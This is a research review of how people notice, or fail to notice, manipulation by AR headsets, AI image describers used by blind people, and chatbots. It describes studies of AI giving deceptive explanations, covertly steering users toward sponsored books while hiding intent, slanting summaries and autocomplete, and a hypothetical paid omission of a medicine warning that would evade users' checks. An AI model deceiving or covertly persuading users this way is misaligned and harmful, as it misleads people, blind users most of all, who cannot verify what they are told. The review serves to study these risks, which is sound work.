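Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting a manipulation doesn't stop people from complying with it. The obstacles are the clearest example. They show that someone can steer wearers without convincing them an object is real, as long as the wearers suspect it might be, obeying is easy, and ignoring the object might hurt. The fruit in the tray is a counterexample, because most people who noticed the manipulation went on to file the documents. Noticing probably helps when people can tell what is really there, and helps much less when they can only tell that something is false.

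The researchers also conclude that the most dangerous manipulations feel the best. In participants' ratings after each task, the shopping and walking manipulations scored about 5.5 out of 7 for plausibility, compared with about 4.3 for the fake blocks and the disguised desk. Participants also found the shopping and walking apps easier to use. These two manipulations were also the most effective, influencing 85% to 88% of participants, against 85% for the blocks and the bin.

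That gap is one person out of 26. The ranking also depends on what counts as success. For the blocks, the researchers counted any touch as a success, and by that rule the trick worked on all 26 people, even though it was one of the least smooth. The evidence supports the weaker but still uncomfortable claim that a manipulation can influence nearly everyone while the app remains pleasant to use.

At first, no participant suspected that the strange events were malicious. When the advertisements started playing, seven people blamed a bug and seven thought they were part of the experiment. One guessed that the app was free and funded by ads, and another thought a sponsor was joking. The seven who suspected the experiment were right, and the researchers acknowledge that their cover story about evaluating apps may have encouraged innocent explanations. Still, several participants said they had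 never thought of a headset as something an attacker could use against them. A person who blames a bug might restart the app and keep using it.

Learning the truth affected people very differently. One participant's trust fell from 90–100% to 30–40%. Another was impressed and reasoned that a system able to fool people must be a good one. Fooling people may show that a system is competent, but it isn't a good reason to trust that the system is honest.

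Touch was the most reliable way to tell real objects from virtual ones. Shadows, colours and blurry edges were less useful, partly because the headset's camera makes real objects look slightly unreal too. One participant found constant checking tiring. People also can't touch a sign across the street, and a shopper can't tell by touch whether the print on a box is genuine. The automatic detectors that Wang and colleagues cite take nearly ten seconds.

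The participants were 26 years old on average and came from a university mailing list. They spent about 25 minutes on the tasks, with an experimenter beside them whenever they walked. Being in a laboratory also gives people a reason to go along with odd objects that they might question at home. Nobody did the tasks without the manipulations. The researchers argue that they didn't need this comparison because people don't walk around obstacles on an empty floor. Their argument is convincing for the obstacles but less so for the shopping, where they partly relied on people's explanations to decide whether a false surface had influenced them.

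Cheng (2025), in *Toward Safer Augmented Reality*, describes an experiment, first published in 2023, that compared people's performance with and without manipulation. Twenty-one people did tasks in which the headset interfered with their sight, hearing or awareness of the room. In a reaction task, the headset blended false coloured boxes into the view. In an attention task built on sequences, most people scored 5 or 6 without interference and 4 with it. The manipulated round came third, so tiredness may explain part of the drop, though practice should have raised scores.

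In a third task, virtual cards floated in front of a monitor showing a real message, which became harder and harder to miss, until its background was flashing in different colours. The cards only drew attention away from the message, without misrepresenting it. A headset could keep a wearer from noticing a warning in the same way, without erasing it. According to Wang and colleagues, the manipulations in this experiment slowed people's reactions, and participants again blamed malfunctions.

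### Believing and remembering the display

Another source, such as a person standing in front of the wearer, may contradict the display. In *May I Still Define Myself?*, Rixen, Funk and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to imagine wearing augmented reality glasses at a conference. The participants then watched a video of a stranger introducing himself, with a label beside him showing his name, age, profession and interests. In one version, the man said he was a bartender or a salesman, but the label listed him as unemployed.

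When the researchers asked what the man's job was, 14 of the 30 participants (46.7%) repeated the label, eight repeated what he had said, and eight gave both answers. The researchers take this as a measure of whom people believed, but it doesn't quite show that people trusted the label over the man's own account. Nobody asked participants whether they had noticed the contradiction, so some may have remembered the written word better than the spoken one. The sample is also too small to show that people favored the label. If they were equally likely to repeat the label or the man, a split at least as uneven as 14 to eight would still occur about 29% of the time.

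The contradiction didn't measurably affect how comfortable people felt or how much they liked the man, so a false label may not create the awkwardness that would prompt the wearer to ask a question. People were somewhat less willing to use such glasses after learning that the display might occasionally show false information. Their average agreement fell from 4.65 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale.

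A wearer can also recognize that a virtual object is fake and later remember it as real. Psychologists call this source confusion, which means remembering something but misremembering where it came from. *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion* (Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic, 2025) gives the example of a man who walks past a virtual coffee shop advertising a future one. He knows it isn't real, but later he tells a friend about the new coffee shop as if it were.

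Petiot and colleagues reviewed five studies of how often people misremember whether an object was real or virtual. In each, people looked at a mixture of both and, after a delay of up to two weeks, said which had been which. In the four studies that used virtual reality, people confused the two 17% to 27% of the time. The fifth is closer to augmented reality, since people saw both virtual and 3D-printed shapes through a webcam. They confused the two more than 40% of the time, which isn't much better than guessing. The rate fell to 27% when people could handle the objects, so touch seems to help memory as well as perception, although a virtual reality study that tested the same idea was inconclusive.

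Geometric shapes have few distinguishing details, so 40% may be too high for ordinary objects. Surprisingly, in three of the five studies, people more often remembered real things as virtual than virtual things as real. This may be because people expect memories of virtual objects to be weaker, so they assume that anything they remember poorly was virtual. If so, the shopper in the pharmacy might half remember a real warning a week later and think her glasses had drawn it. Someone who wanted people to doubt a true warning could benefit from this confusion without showing them anything false.

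### Altered views of other people

Software also alters how people look to each other, most commonly in video calls. Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, tested the effects in two online experiments with a total of 2,000 participants. Each participant watched six clips, about 40 seconds long, of strangers talking about someone they knew. Three of the strangers told the truth and three lied. Some clips were unaltered, some had smoothed skin, adjusted lighting and a virtual background, and in others an animated avatar replaced the speaker. Microsoft Teams offers all of these features.

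In the first experiment, each participant saw only one kind of clip. In the second, each saw two of every kind, which is more like an ordinary meeting where some people use filters and others don't. After every clip, participants said how trustworthy the speaker seemed, whether the speaker was lying and how confident they were in that judgement.

Participants trusted speakers less mainly when avatars appeared alongside real faces. In the experiment that mixed them, unaltered speakers scored 0.50 for trustworthiness on a scale from 0 to 1, retouched speakers 0.48 and avatars 0.42. The drop for avatars was modest, about a third of a point on the five-point scale participants used. Participants who saw only avatars gave an average score of 0.49, compared with 0.51 from those who saw only unaltered speakers. Retouching had no measurable effect on trust when every speaker was retouched.

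Participants' confidence in their own judgements changed only in the mixed experiment, where it fell from 0.57 for unaltered speakers to 0.56 for retouched ones and 0.53 for avatars.

Participants' accuracy in telling truth from lies didn't change measurably in either experiment. They were right between 51% and 54% of the time with every kind of clip, when guessing would have given 50%. Judging at least five clips correctly doubled their pay, so they had a reason to try. They also didn't become more suspicious. They judged 58% to 62% of the statements to be true regardless of how the speaker looked, and they recognised fewer than half of the lies.

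Altering a face may still make lies harder to detect. Participants' accuracy was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall, and the experiments couldn't reliably detect a change of one or two percentage points. The clips also showed strangers making claims that participants couldn't check. Someone who knows a colleague well may notice cues that an avatar would hide.

Participants paid attention to different cues when the speaker appeared as an avatar. When asked about their last clip, 42% of those who had seen an unaltered speaker said that gaze and eye contact had influenced their judgement, compared with 17% of those who had seen an avatar. With avatars, they relied more on tone of voice, fluency and whether the story was consistent. They felt less sure of their judgements, but losing sight of facial expressions and body language reduced their accuracy only a little. This may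 be because those cues are poor guides to lying, as past research has found.

These experiments differ from the headset studies because the alterations weren't meant to mislead anyone about what the speakers said, and the avatars were obvious. Participants in the mixed experiment counted an average of 2.2 avatars when there were two. Far fewer people commented on the retouching, and those who did mostly mentioned blurred backgrounds or odd lighting. Participants also lost trust in the speakers rather than in the software, even though half of the statements made by avatars were true.

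A headset that retouched the face of everyone its wearer met would resemble the first experiment, where there were no unaltered faces for comparison and retouching made no measurable difference to trust.

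## How do blind people judge AI descriptions they cannot check by sight?

A blind person who uses a phone app to read a medicine label aloud can't check the reading by looking. Blind and low-vision people already depend on AI for facts about what is in front of them. They are the closest existing equivalent of the users Anderson imagined, and they have had years to learn when to doubt a description.

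In the studies of blind people discussed here, apps misread labels and misidentified objects, but no researcher tested deception by making an app mislead people on purpose.

The mistakes still harm some users. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, report on a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that included 290 blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions. About half used them every day, and 93% used them to read text. Sixty-one of the 290 (21%) said an AI mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One participant asked for the directions on a tube of medicated cream, and the AI gave instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. Another avoided serious mistakes on a tax form only by checking the AI's answers with a person.

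Both of these people caught the mistake. Survey respondents can only report mistakes they noticed, so the 21% may be too low. The gap between blind and sighted users may also come partly from what they use the tools for, since blind users more often need help with medical and financial documents.

### Two weeks with a talking camera

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app to use for two weeks in late 2024. The user took a photo, OpenAI's GPT-4o model described it in one sentence, and the user could then ask questions about it. After each use, the app asked how much the person trusted the information. The study collected 551 diary entries, 446 of them with ratings.

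The one-sentence descriptions were very accurate. The researchers compared each one with its photo and gave it 3 points if it contained nothing false, 2 if it contained one false detail and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.9, and about 92% of the descriptions scored 3.

The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Participants asked 549 questions that their photos contained enough information to answer, and for 122 of them (22.2%) the app said something false. It gave no relevant answer to another 81, so 26% of the answers it did give were at least partly false. The app did worst on questions about text and graphics, saying something false in response to 54 of 156. Some of these mistakes were small but dangerous, such as giving a medicine dose as 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The app sometimes refused to read text it treated as sensitive, but it tended to answer confidently when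 text was illegible.

A likely reason for the gap is that a model can write a one-sentence description using only what is obvious in the photo, but has to find a particular detail to answer a question. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human approval also contributes, in which case some of the false answers would be more than simple errors. The study didn't test this explanation, and GPT-4o may just have been bad at reading small print. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

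Participants' trust averaged 3.76 out of 5, where 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 meant "trustworthy". They gave one of the two lowest scores to only 26 of the 446 rated entries. Each rating covered a whole entry, which could include a good description and several bad answers, so the ratings don't show how much people believed any particular false statement.

The low scores typically came from people who found out at once that the app was wrong, by acting on its answer or asking someone. One participant asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it. The app said that no mould was visible, but a friend nearby could see some. If the friend had been out of the room, the participant might have given the same false answer a good rating.

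### Did trust follow accuracy?

The same group had run an earlier diary study of an app with an older kind of captioning model, which scored only 1.96 out of 3 for accuracy. People trusted the newer, better app more. Its trust rating converts to 3.07 on a four-point scale, while the older app averaged 2.43.

This is encouraging, but the two accuracy scores aren't fully comparable. In the earlier study, a description got the top score if it matched how a person would describe the scene. In the later one, it only had to avoid false statements, which is easier in a single sentence. The two studies also covered different periods of use, and people's general opinion of AI may have improved between them.

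The newer study offers less evidence that trust followed accuracy. Participants gave low ratings more often when they wanted text read out, the task at which the app was least accurate. But Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues attribute those ratings to the app's refusals and to its summarising some labels while reading others in full. A blind user can hear those faults, but can't hear that a dose stated in a fluent sentence is wrong. Trust seems to have depended on the mistakes that people discovered, which may be a small and unrepresentative share of the mistakes the app made.

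### How blind users check a description

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) is an early and detailed account of how blind people catch mistakes in AI descriptions, based on interviews with 26 blind people in autumn 2023. Only seven of them used an app built on a large language model at the time, so many of their stories concern older tools, but the same methods work with newer ones.

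Many users start by testing an app where they already know the answer. One tried Be My AI, an app based on an OpenAI model, in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Such tests take little effort and show people what kinds of mistake to expect. They are less useful for judging whether the app has read an unfamiliar label correctly, which is what people need it for.

Blind people can answer some questions immediately with their other senses. One person tells cans of beans from cans of corn by shaking them. An app described a package to another person as possibly an ice pop, but the person could feel corn on the cob under the cellophane. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that when an app's assessment of whether fruit is ripe is uncertain, it should tell the user to feel and smell the fruit. These checks are quick and private, but they don't work on print, distant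 objects or products in identical packages.

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, found that blind and low-vision people caught on average only half of a recognition app's mistakes, even though they could handle the products and photograph them from several angles. The study asked 12 participants to identify 15 products at home with the app, including Coke and Diet Coke and two flavours of the same sparkling water, and to say when it was wrong. When they repeated the task, they decided faster but didn't catch a significantly larger share of the mistakes.

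Blind people can use context to catch mistakes that make no sense. Users of text-reading apps know that "dot corn" at the end of a web address means "dot com", and one of them correctly guessed that "Heetos" were Cheetos. This takes no extra time, and experienced users do it without thinking. It fails when the mistake sounds plausible. One interviewee had paperwork due on "10/01", meaning January 10th, but the app read the date as October 1st.

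Users can also challenge the app's descriptions. One told Be My AI that it had misread a phone extension, and the app apologised. Another asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo might be a white cane, and the app still called it a hiking pole. Both users already knew the correct answer. For someone who didn't, an apology or a repeated answer would be poor evidence of whether the original description was right.

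Taking another photo is a natural next step, since bad photos often cause mistakes. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, using 1,859 photos that blind people took of household products. They kept only photos in which sighted researchers could identify the product. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified 98.5% of the products in clear photos, but 74.9% in photos with flaws such as blur or bad framing, and 69.4% when a photo had several flaws. A caption had to get the product, brand and variety right, so some of the failures were incomplete rather than false.

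A better photo therefore helps a lot, but getting one is hard. Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, and 63% said they usually needed two or three photos to identify a product. Nearly half spent two to four minutes on it, and a fifth spent five to nine. Only six people were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo had been rejected. A user who doesn't know what went wrong may take a second photo with the same fault and get the same false answer, which will then seem confirmed.

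A second app can expose a mistake without correcting it. One person Alharbi and colleagues interviewed photographed a room, and one app reported a clock while the other reported a hat, so the person still did not know what was there. Two apps can also make the same mistake. For some photos, including one of a tube of cortisone cream, none of the four models Garg and colleagues tested identified the product fully and correctly.

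Blind people who check one app's description against another's may be asking nearly the same model twice. Garg and colleagues note that Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT, three of the tools their respondents used most, all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4-class models.

The person with the misread phone extension found a better check by ringing the number. It reached the school counsellor's phone, so the app had been wrong. Few facts are this easy to test by acting on them, and testing a medicine dose that way would be unsafe.

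### Asking someone who can see

Blind people can often check a description by asking a sighted person. The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed arranged this help in advance for important matters and otherwise asked whoever was around. One doubted an app's description of a vending machine in a staff room, then confirmed it by asking a colleague who had just come in.

Like AI tools, human helpers can misread labels, and getting their help takes time and reduces privacy. In the foundation's survey, 60% of people who used AI descriptions said they would rather have an AI tool than a human read them sensitive information, as long as the tool didn't save or share the images.

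Perhaps for these reasons, people don't often ask for sighted help. More than half of the respondents in the survey by Garg and colleagues rarely, if ever, checked product descriptions with a sighted person. Around 45% said they relied mostly or almost always on AI alone to read medicine labels. Some had found mistakes in drug names only because they knew their prescriptions or because the pills were lasting too long.

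### Comparing nine descriptions at once

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a prototype that automates checking a description with a second app. The prototype sends the same photo and question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. A model's answers vary somewhat at random, so repeated runs show which details are guesses. Adding models from other companies can reveal a mistake that one model makes every time.

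A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then breaks the nine descriptions into single facts and groups those that concern the same thing. It merges them into one description that keeps the alternatives and counts how many descriptions support each. For example, all three GPT runs and two of the Gemini runs might describe a piece of furniture as a small side table, while one Claude run describes it as a nightstand. The prototype also produces a shorter, three-part summary of what the models agree on, where they disagree, and what only one of them mentioned.

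Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried it on nine images, chosen because they were blurry, hard for models to interpret or open to subjective judgment. Each person got a single description for three images, all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with its summary for the last three. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything that seemed false, speculative or a matter of opinion. The totals for each format follow.

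| Format | Claims flagged | Correctly flagged as false or speculative | False alarms | Opinions or irrelevant remarks | Average reliability rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single description | 24 | 18 | 5 | 1 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 101 | 69 | 17 | 15 | 4.76 |
| Merged description and summary | 118 | 91 | 13 | 14 | 3.93 |

In the paper's main result, people flagged 4.9 times as many claims as unreliable with the merged description and summary as with a single description (118 versus 24). These counts include false alarms, but the ratio is almost the same for claims that people correctly flagged as false or speculative (91 versus 18). False alarms rose from 5 to 13 but fell from 21% to 11% of all flagged claims, so participants were more discerning as well as more suspicious.

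The improvement is probably smaller than it sounds, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one, so participants who saw all nine had more to find. The paper doesn't report how many unreliable claims each format contained, so we can't tell what share of them participants caught or how many they still believed.

When participants in the study saw a single description, they mostly doubted it for lacking detail, and sometimes for using hedging words such as "appears". Relying on hedging words can mislead people. One participant judged the description of a chart very reliable because it didn't say "perhaps", although descriptions of that chart contained some of the study's factual errors. When participants saw several descriptions, inconsistency was the reason for about 95% of the claims they flagged. Checking for inconsistency usually helped, but one person doubted a correct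 statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

Chen and colleagues say they aimed to calibrate how reliable people think the descriptions are. Ratings fell, which was probably right for images this difficult, but a tool that made people doubt every description would have lowered them too. Calibrated trust also has to stay high when a description deserves it, and the study included no set of easy images to test that.

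Participants liked the prototype, and 11 of the 15 ranked the summary first among the formats. The full list was less popular because a screen reader speaks one description after another, and the listener has to remember them all. Some participants found even the merged description too much. Participants mainly wanted such comparisons when the stakes were high, such as when following a tornado's path.

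### Which checks would catch a lie?

Suppose a blind shopper's AI glasses describe a painkiller but leave out its warning about blood thinners because the seller paid for the omission. No participant in these studies used a tool like this, so the following is an inference from how the participants' checks work.

Taking another photo or running the same model again would not help the shopper, because a rule to skip one seller's warnings gives the same result every time. She might even trust the glasses more, since participants in the study by Chen and colleagues took inconsistency as their main sign of trouble. A paid omission repeated nine times would seem more reliable than the varying answers that a model without such a rule might give about a blurry label.

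A second app from another company could expose the omission if it used a different model. If it used the same model, it could still expose a deception caused by an instruction that the maker of the glasses had added, but it might repeat one that the model had learned in training. Agreement between tools is therefore stronger evidence when the tools are more independent.

The three-company prototype would help if only one of the models left out the warning, because the summary could show that the other two had mentioned it. If two left it out, the warning would appear as a detail that only one model mentioned, and participants tended to distrust such details. A single model also writes the summary. If that model hid a disagreement, the shopper would have to search the nine original descriptions to find it, and most participants found the full list too tiring to use.

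Touch and hearing are independent checks because they don't rely on the glasses, share their faults, or answer to whoever controls them. No instruction to the glasses can change how a can sounds when someone shakes it. But someone who wanted to deceive the shopper would avoid lying about anything she could feel or hear, and would lie instead about something like the print on a box. Checking whether a reading makes sense in context has a similar weakness. It would catch an instruction to chew a cream, but a deceiver would avoid such an obvious error, and a reading that only left out one warning wouldn't seem odd.

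Testing the glasses on familiar things could lead the shopper to trust them when she shouldn't. If they misled people only about one seller's products, they would pass every test in her own kitchen. One participant in the diary study gradually stopped cross-checking the app after it had repeatedly been right. That is reasonable if a tool makes mistakes at random, but it would make selective deception harder to detect.

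A sighted person who picks up the box and reads it has the best chance of finding the missing warning. But the shopper has to ask about that particular box, and a fluent, consistent reading gives her no reason to. Routine checks would work better because they don't depend on suspicion. One of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed periodically asks the driver of a transport service for disabled people what colour their shirt is, to see whether the app got it right. The same habit could catch a paid lie, as long as some of the questions are about things that someone would pay to lie about.

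## Do people notice when an AI slants what it tells them?

Sighted people are in much the same position as blind users when an AI summarises an article they haven't read. False statements and false explanations should be easier to catch than paid recommendations or omissions. A reader can look up a false statement and check a false explanation for gaps in its logic, but a paid recommendation may contain nothing false, and an omission leaves nothing to look up.

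### False verdicts and false explanations

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) asked 128 people to judge whether 14 news headlines were true, before and after reading an explanation. The language model GPT-3 wrote an honest and a deceptive explanation for each headline by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". Participants didn't know that some explanations were deceptive. The table gives their accuracy, which takes into account how definite each answer was.

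| | Before any explanation | After an honest one | After a deceptive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

Honest explanations helped a lot, so people had good reason to listen to them. But people also listened to deceptive explanations, which left them far worse at recognising false headlines than they had been on their own. It made no measurable difference whether the explanations were attributed to a human fact-checker or an AI.

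A larger experiment separated the effect of a false verdict from the effect of the explanation given with it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then gave its verdict on each headline, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could revise their rating. About half the participants saw only the verdict, while the others also saw an explanation.

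By the paper's estimates, calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32. Calling a true headline false lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a false explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, most of the change came from the false verdict rather than the explanation.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. A more mundane explanation is that people who already leaned toward the correct rating had less room to change it when the AI agreed with them. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

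Neither study shows whether people trusted the honest explanations more than the deceptive ones. The first compared trust only between the human and AI labels, which scored 3.74 and 3.72. The second measured trust only once, at the end, after every participant had received both true and false verdicts.

Bad logic in the AI's explanations helped people resist them. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said the organisation was launching a bus tour for a campaign with a different name, which wouldn't show that the headline was true even if the tour were real. When explanations for false headlines had this kind of logical gap, belief was 0.35 points lower than when the reasoning was valid. The researchers conclude that logic didn't matter for true headlines, but the estimated effect there was almost as large (0.31) and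 missed statistical significance only because the estimate was too uncertain.

Other expected defences did little. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably harder to mislead. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by false verdicts given without an explanation, though adding an explanation didn't widen that gap.

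The researchers used GPT-3, which is now very old, but they picked its best explanations, so the results don't depend on the model being reliable. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, also tested trivia and printed an example with its labels reversed. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and lists the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. This doesn't affect the results for headlines, but every author had independently checked the explanations, and none of them caught a plausible but false one about matte black paint.

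### Paid recommendations

OpenAI promises that advertisers can't influence ChatGPT's answers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether a chatbot not bound by such a promise could sway people's choices. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so someone choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

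Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the average share of the named books that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
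| Chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot did so with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot did so while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people in the ordinary persuasion group reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot had pushed, so the hard part was suspecting bias at all.

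When the researchers told the models to hide what they were doing, 14.6% of people reported bias. Judging from the paper's figures, about 10% did so even when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. Hidden persuasion therefore raised the share of people who reported bias by roughly five percentage points, and the share who chose a sponsored book by about 14.

The labels seem to have changed little. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, although the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points. The two groups also took part a few weeks apart. People in the label group probably noticed the label despite their low detection score, since someone who read "Sponsored" and saw nothing biased about an open advertisement would have scored zero. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people registered the label without treating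 the chatbot's arguments as a sales pitch.

People also didn't regret their choices much. When offered a dollar instead of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups didn't differ significantly. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The researchers think people were genuinely convinced. That makes the persuasion harder to detect, because customers who are happy with a purchase have no reason to investigate what led them to it.

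The stakes were low, since the books cost $10 or less and participants weren't spending their own money. The researchers also asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, which removed an obvious check. On the other hand, real advertisers would not sponsor books at random, and people would probably find it harder to notice a chatbot promoting something close to what they wanted. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test set for how people judge advertising in chatbot answers, notes that researchers have done little systematic work on disclosure, so much of the current evidence comes from this one experiment.

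Users may be able to weaken an AI's steering without noticing it. Across ten open-source models, the most effective request tested in *Just Ask for a Table* cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average, and in two OpenAI models it cut them to zero. A table may work because every product gets the same rows, which makes it harder to praise one and say little about the others.

### Slanted summaries and suggestions

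A summary can also slant an issue through its choice of points. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results pages about four debated topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its position than people who saw none. Their attitudes shifted more when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

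The order of ordinary search results can have this effect on its own. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, researchers slanted the ranking of pages about whether people are born gay or choose to be. The number of participants who held the favoured view rose from 135 to 159, an increase of 17.8%.

Spoken answers may leave even less room for a second opinion, because someone wearing glasses without a display gets an answer without a list of other results. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, published in 2022, reports experiments with a simulated voice assistant that favoured one election candidate. One question and answer increased the number of people supporting that candidate by 43.8%, and six questions and answers increased it by 65.8%. These percentages are relative to the initial number of supporters, so if half the group had backed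 the candidate at the start, a 43.8% increase would mean about 22 more people in every hundred. The topics and participants differed too much for a fair comparison with the search experiment.

A biased writing assistant can change people's opinions without their noticing the bias. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an AI suggested text that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most of them were unaware of the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale.

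Biased AI autocomplete suggestions affected people's views even when they didn't use the suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warning participants about the bias didn't reduce the shift in their views.

Interviews with 19 people who watched replays of their own writing sessions suggest why the slant is hard to see. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people stopped searching their memories for ideas and started judging and developing the ones the assistant suggested. Someone writing this way checks whether each suggestion is reasonable, and most people in the autocomplete experiments thought the suggestions were. To notice the slant, they would have had to ask which arguments the assistant never suggested.

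These shifts may not last. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), an earlier experiment of this kind, describes the change as probably temporary and no larger than the effect of ordinary advertising. That is reasonable for one laboratory session, but less reassuring for an assistant that someone uses for every email. Testing the effect of such regular use would take a much longer study.

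AI can also slant how people come across to others. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, had 2,939 people write short political opinions with and without AI help, then asked 11,091 others to infer what the writers were like. With AI help, the writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more socially privileged. Many of these changes bothered the writers, but even after learning about the changes, they still preferred the AI-assisted versions. The researchers reduced the distortion by training the AI, but people then accepted its text less often. A company that trains its AI on users' approval would therefore have trouble fixing this, even if everyone agreed it was a fault.

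### What the user never hears

It is harder to notice when AI glasses leave out a medicine's warning than when they misstate it. None of the experiments described here removed one important fact from an otherwise accurate answer and then asked people if anything was missing.

When told to persuade, the chatbots in the book experiment used an average of 67 more words to describe a sponsored book than an unsponsored one. They often described the other books in a flat, hurried way or added caveats. The conversations that relied most on these two tactics were the most likely to end with someone choosing a sponsored book. Praise for the sponsored books was not linked to that choice, partly because the chatbots praised them nearly every time. Salvi and colleagues compare the result to "selective neglect". The result is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. Some customers may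 have prompted more of these tactics and also been easier to persuade.

"Neglect" may not be the best word for the hidden version, because models that had to conceal their intent almost stopped giving the other books worse descriptions, although they kept adding caveats. Fewer people noticed the bias, perhaps because they no longer saw two dull lines beside an enthusiastic paragraph. Leaving a book out altogether would also remove that contrast.

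Asking directly can make it harder for an AI to mislead by omission. If the shopper asks whether the box carries any warnings, the AI in her glasses has to mention the one about blood thinners, refuse to answer or say something false. But she has to know enough to ask. Most people know that medicines come with warnings, while someone asking for a summary of an unfamiliar court case may not know what it should include.

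### How accurate are AI news answers?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest tests of how AI assistants relay the news, found significant problems in nearly half of their answers. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked on it with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists assessed nearly 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

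According to the report by the EBU and BBC, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that hadn't made it. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant stayed below 25%. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that 20% of all answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts. That figure is the best guide to how often a reader would come away believing something false, since a sourcing problem such as a missing link doesn't necessarily mislead anyone about the news.

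As far as anyone knows, these are errors. The journalists judged whether answers were right, and nothing in the results suggests the mistakes served a company or government. The assistants had also improved in the BBC's own tests, where the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one, according to ASIS, an association for security professionals.

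*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish research organisation presented a repeat of the study in January 2026, with similar results. In May, the startup Forum AI published a test that put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so its figures warrant more caution than the journalists' assessments.

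Forum AI found that the answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. If this holds up, readers who judge an answer by its polish would do worse than if they ignored it. Forum AI also found that Grok mostly leaned right politically and the other three leaned left. These slants could come from the models' training text or from their developers' choices, and it's impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

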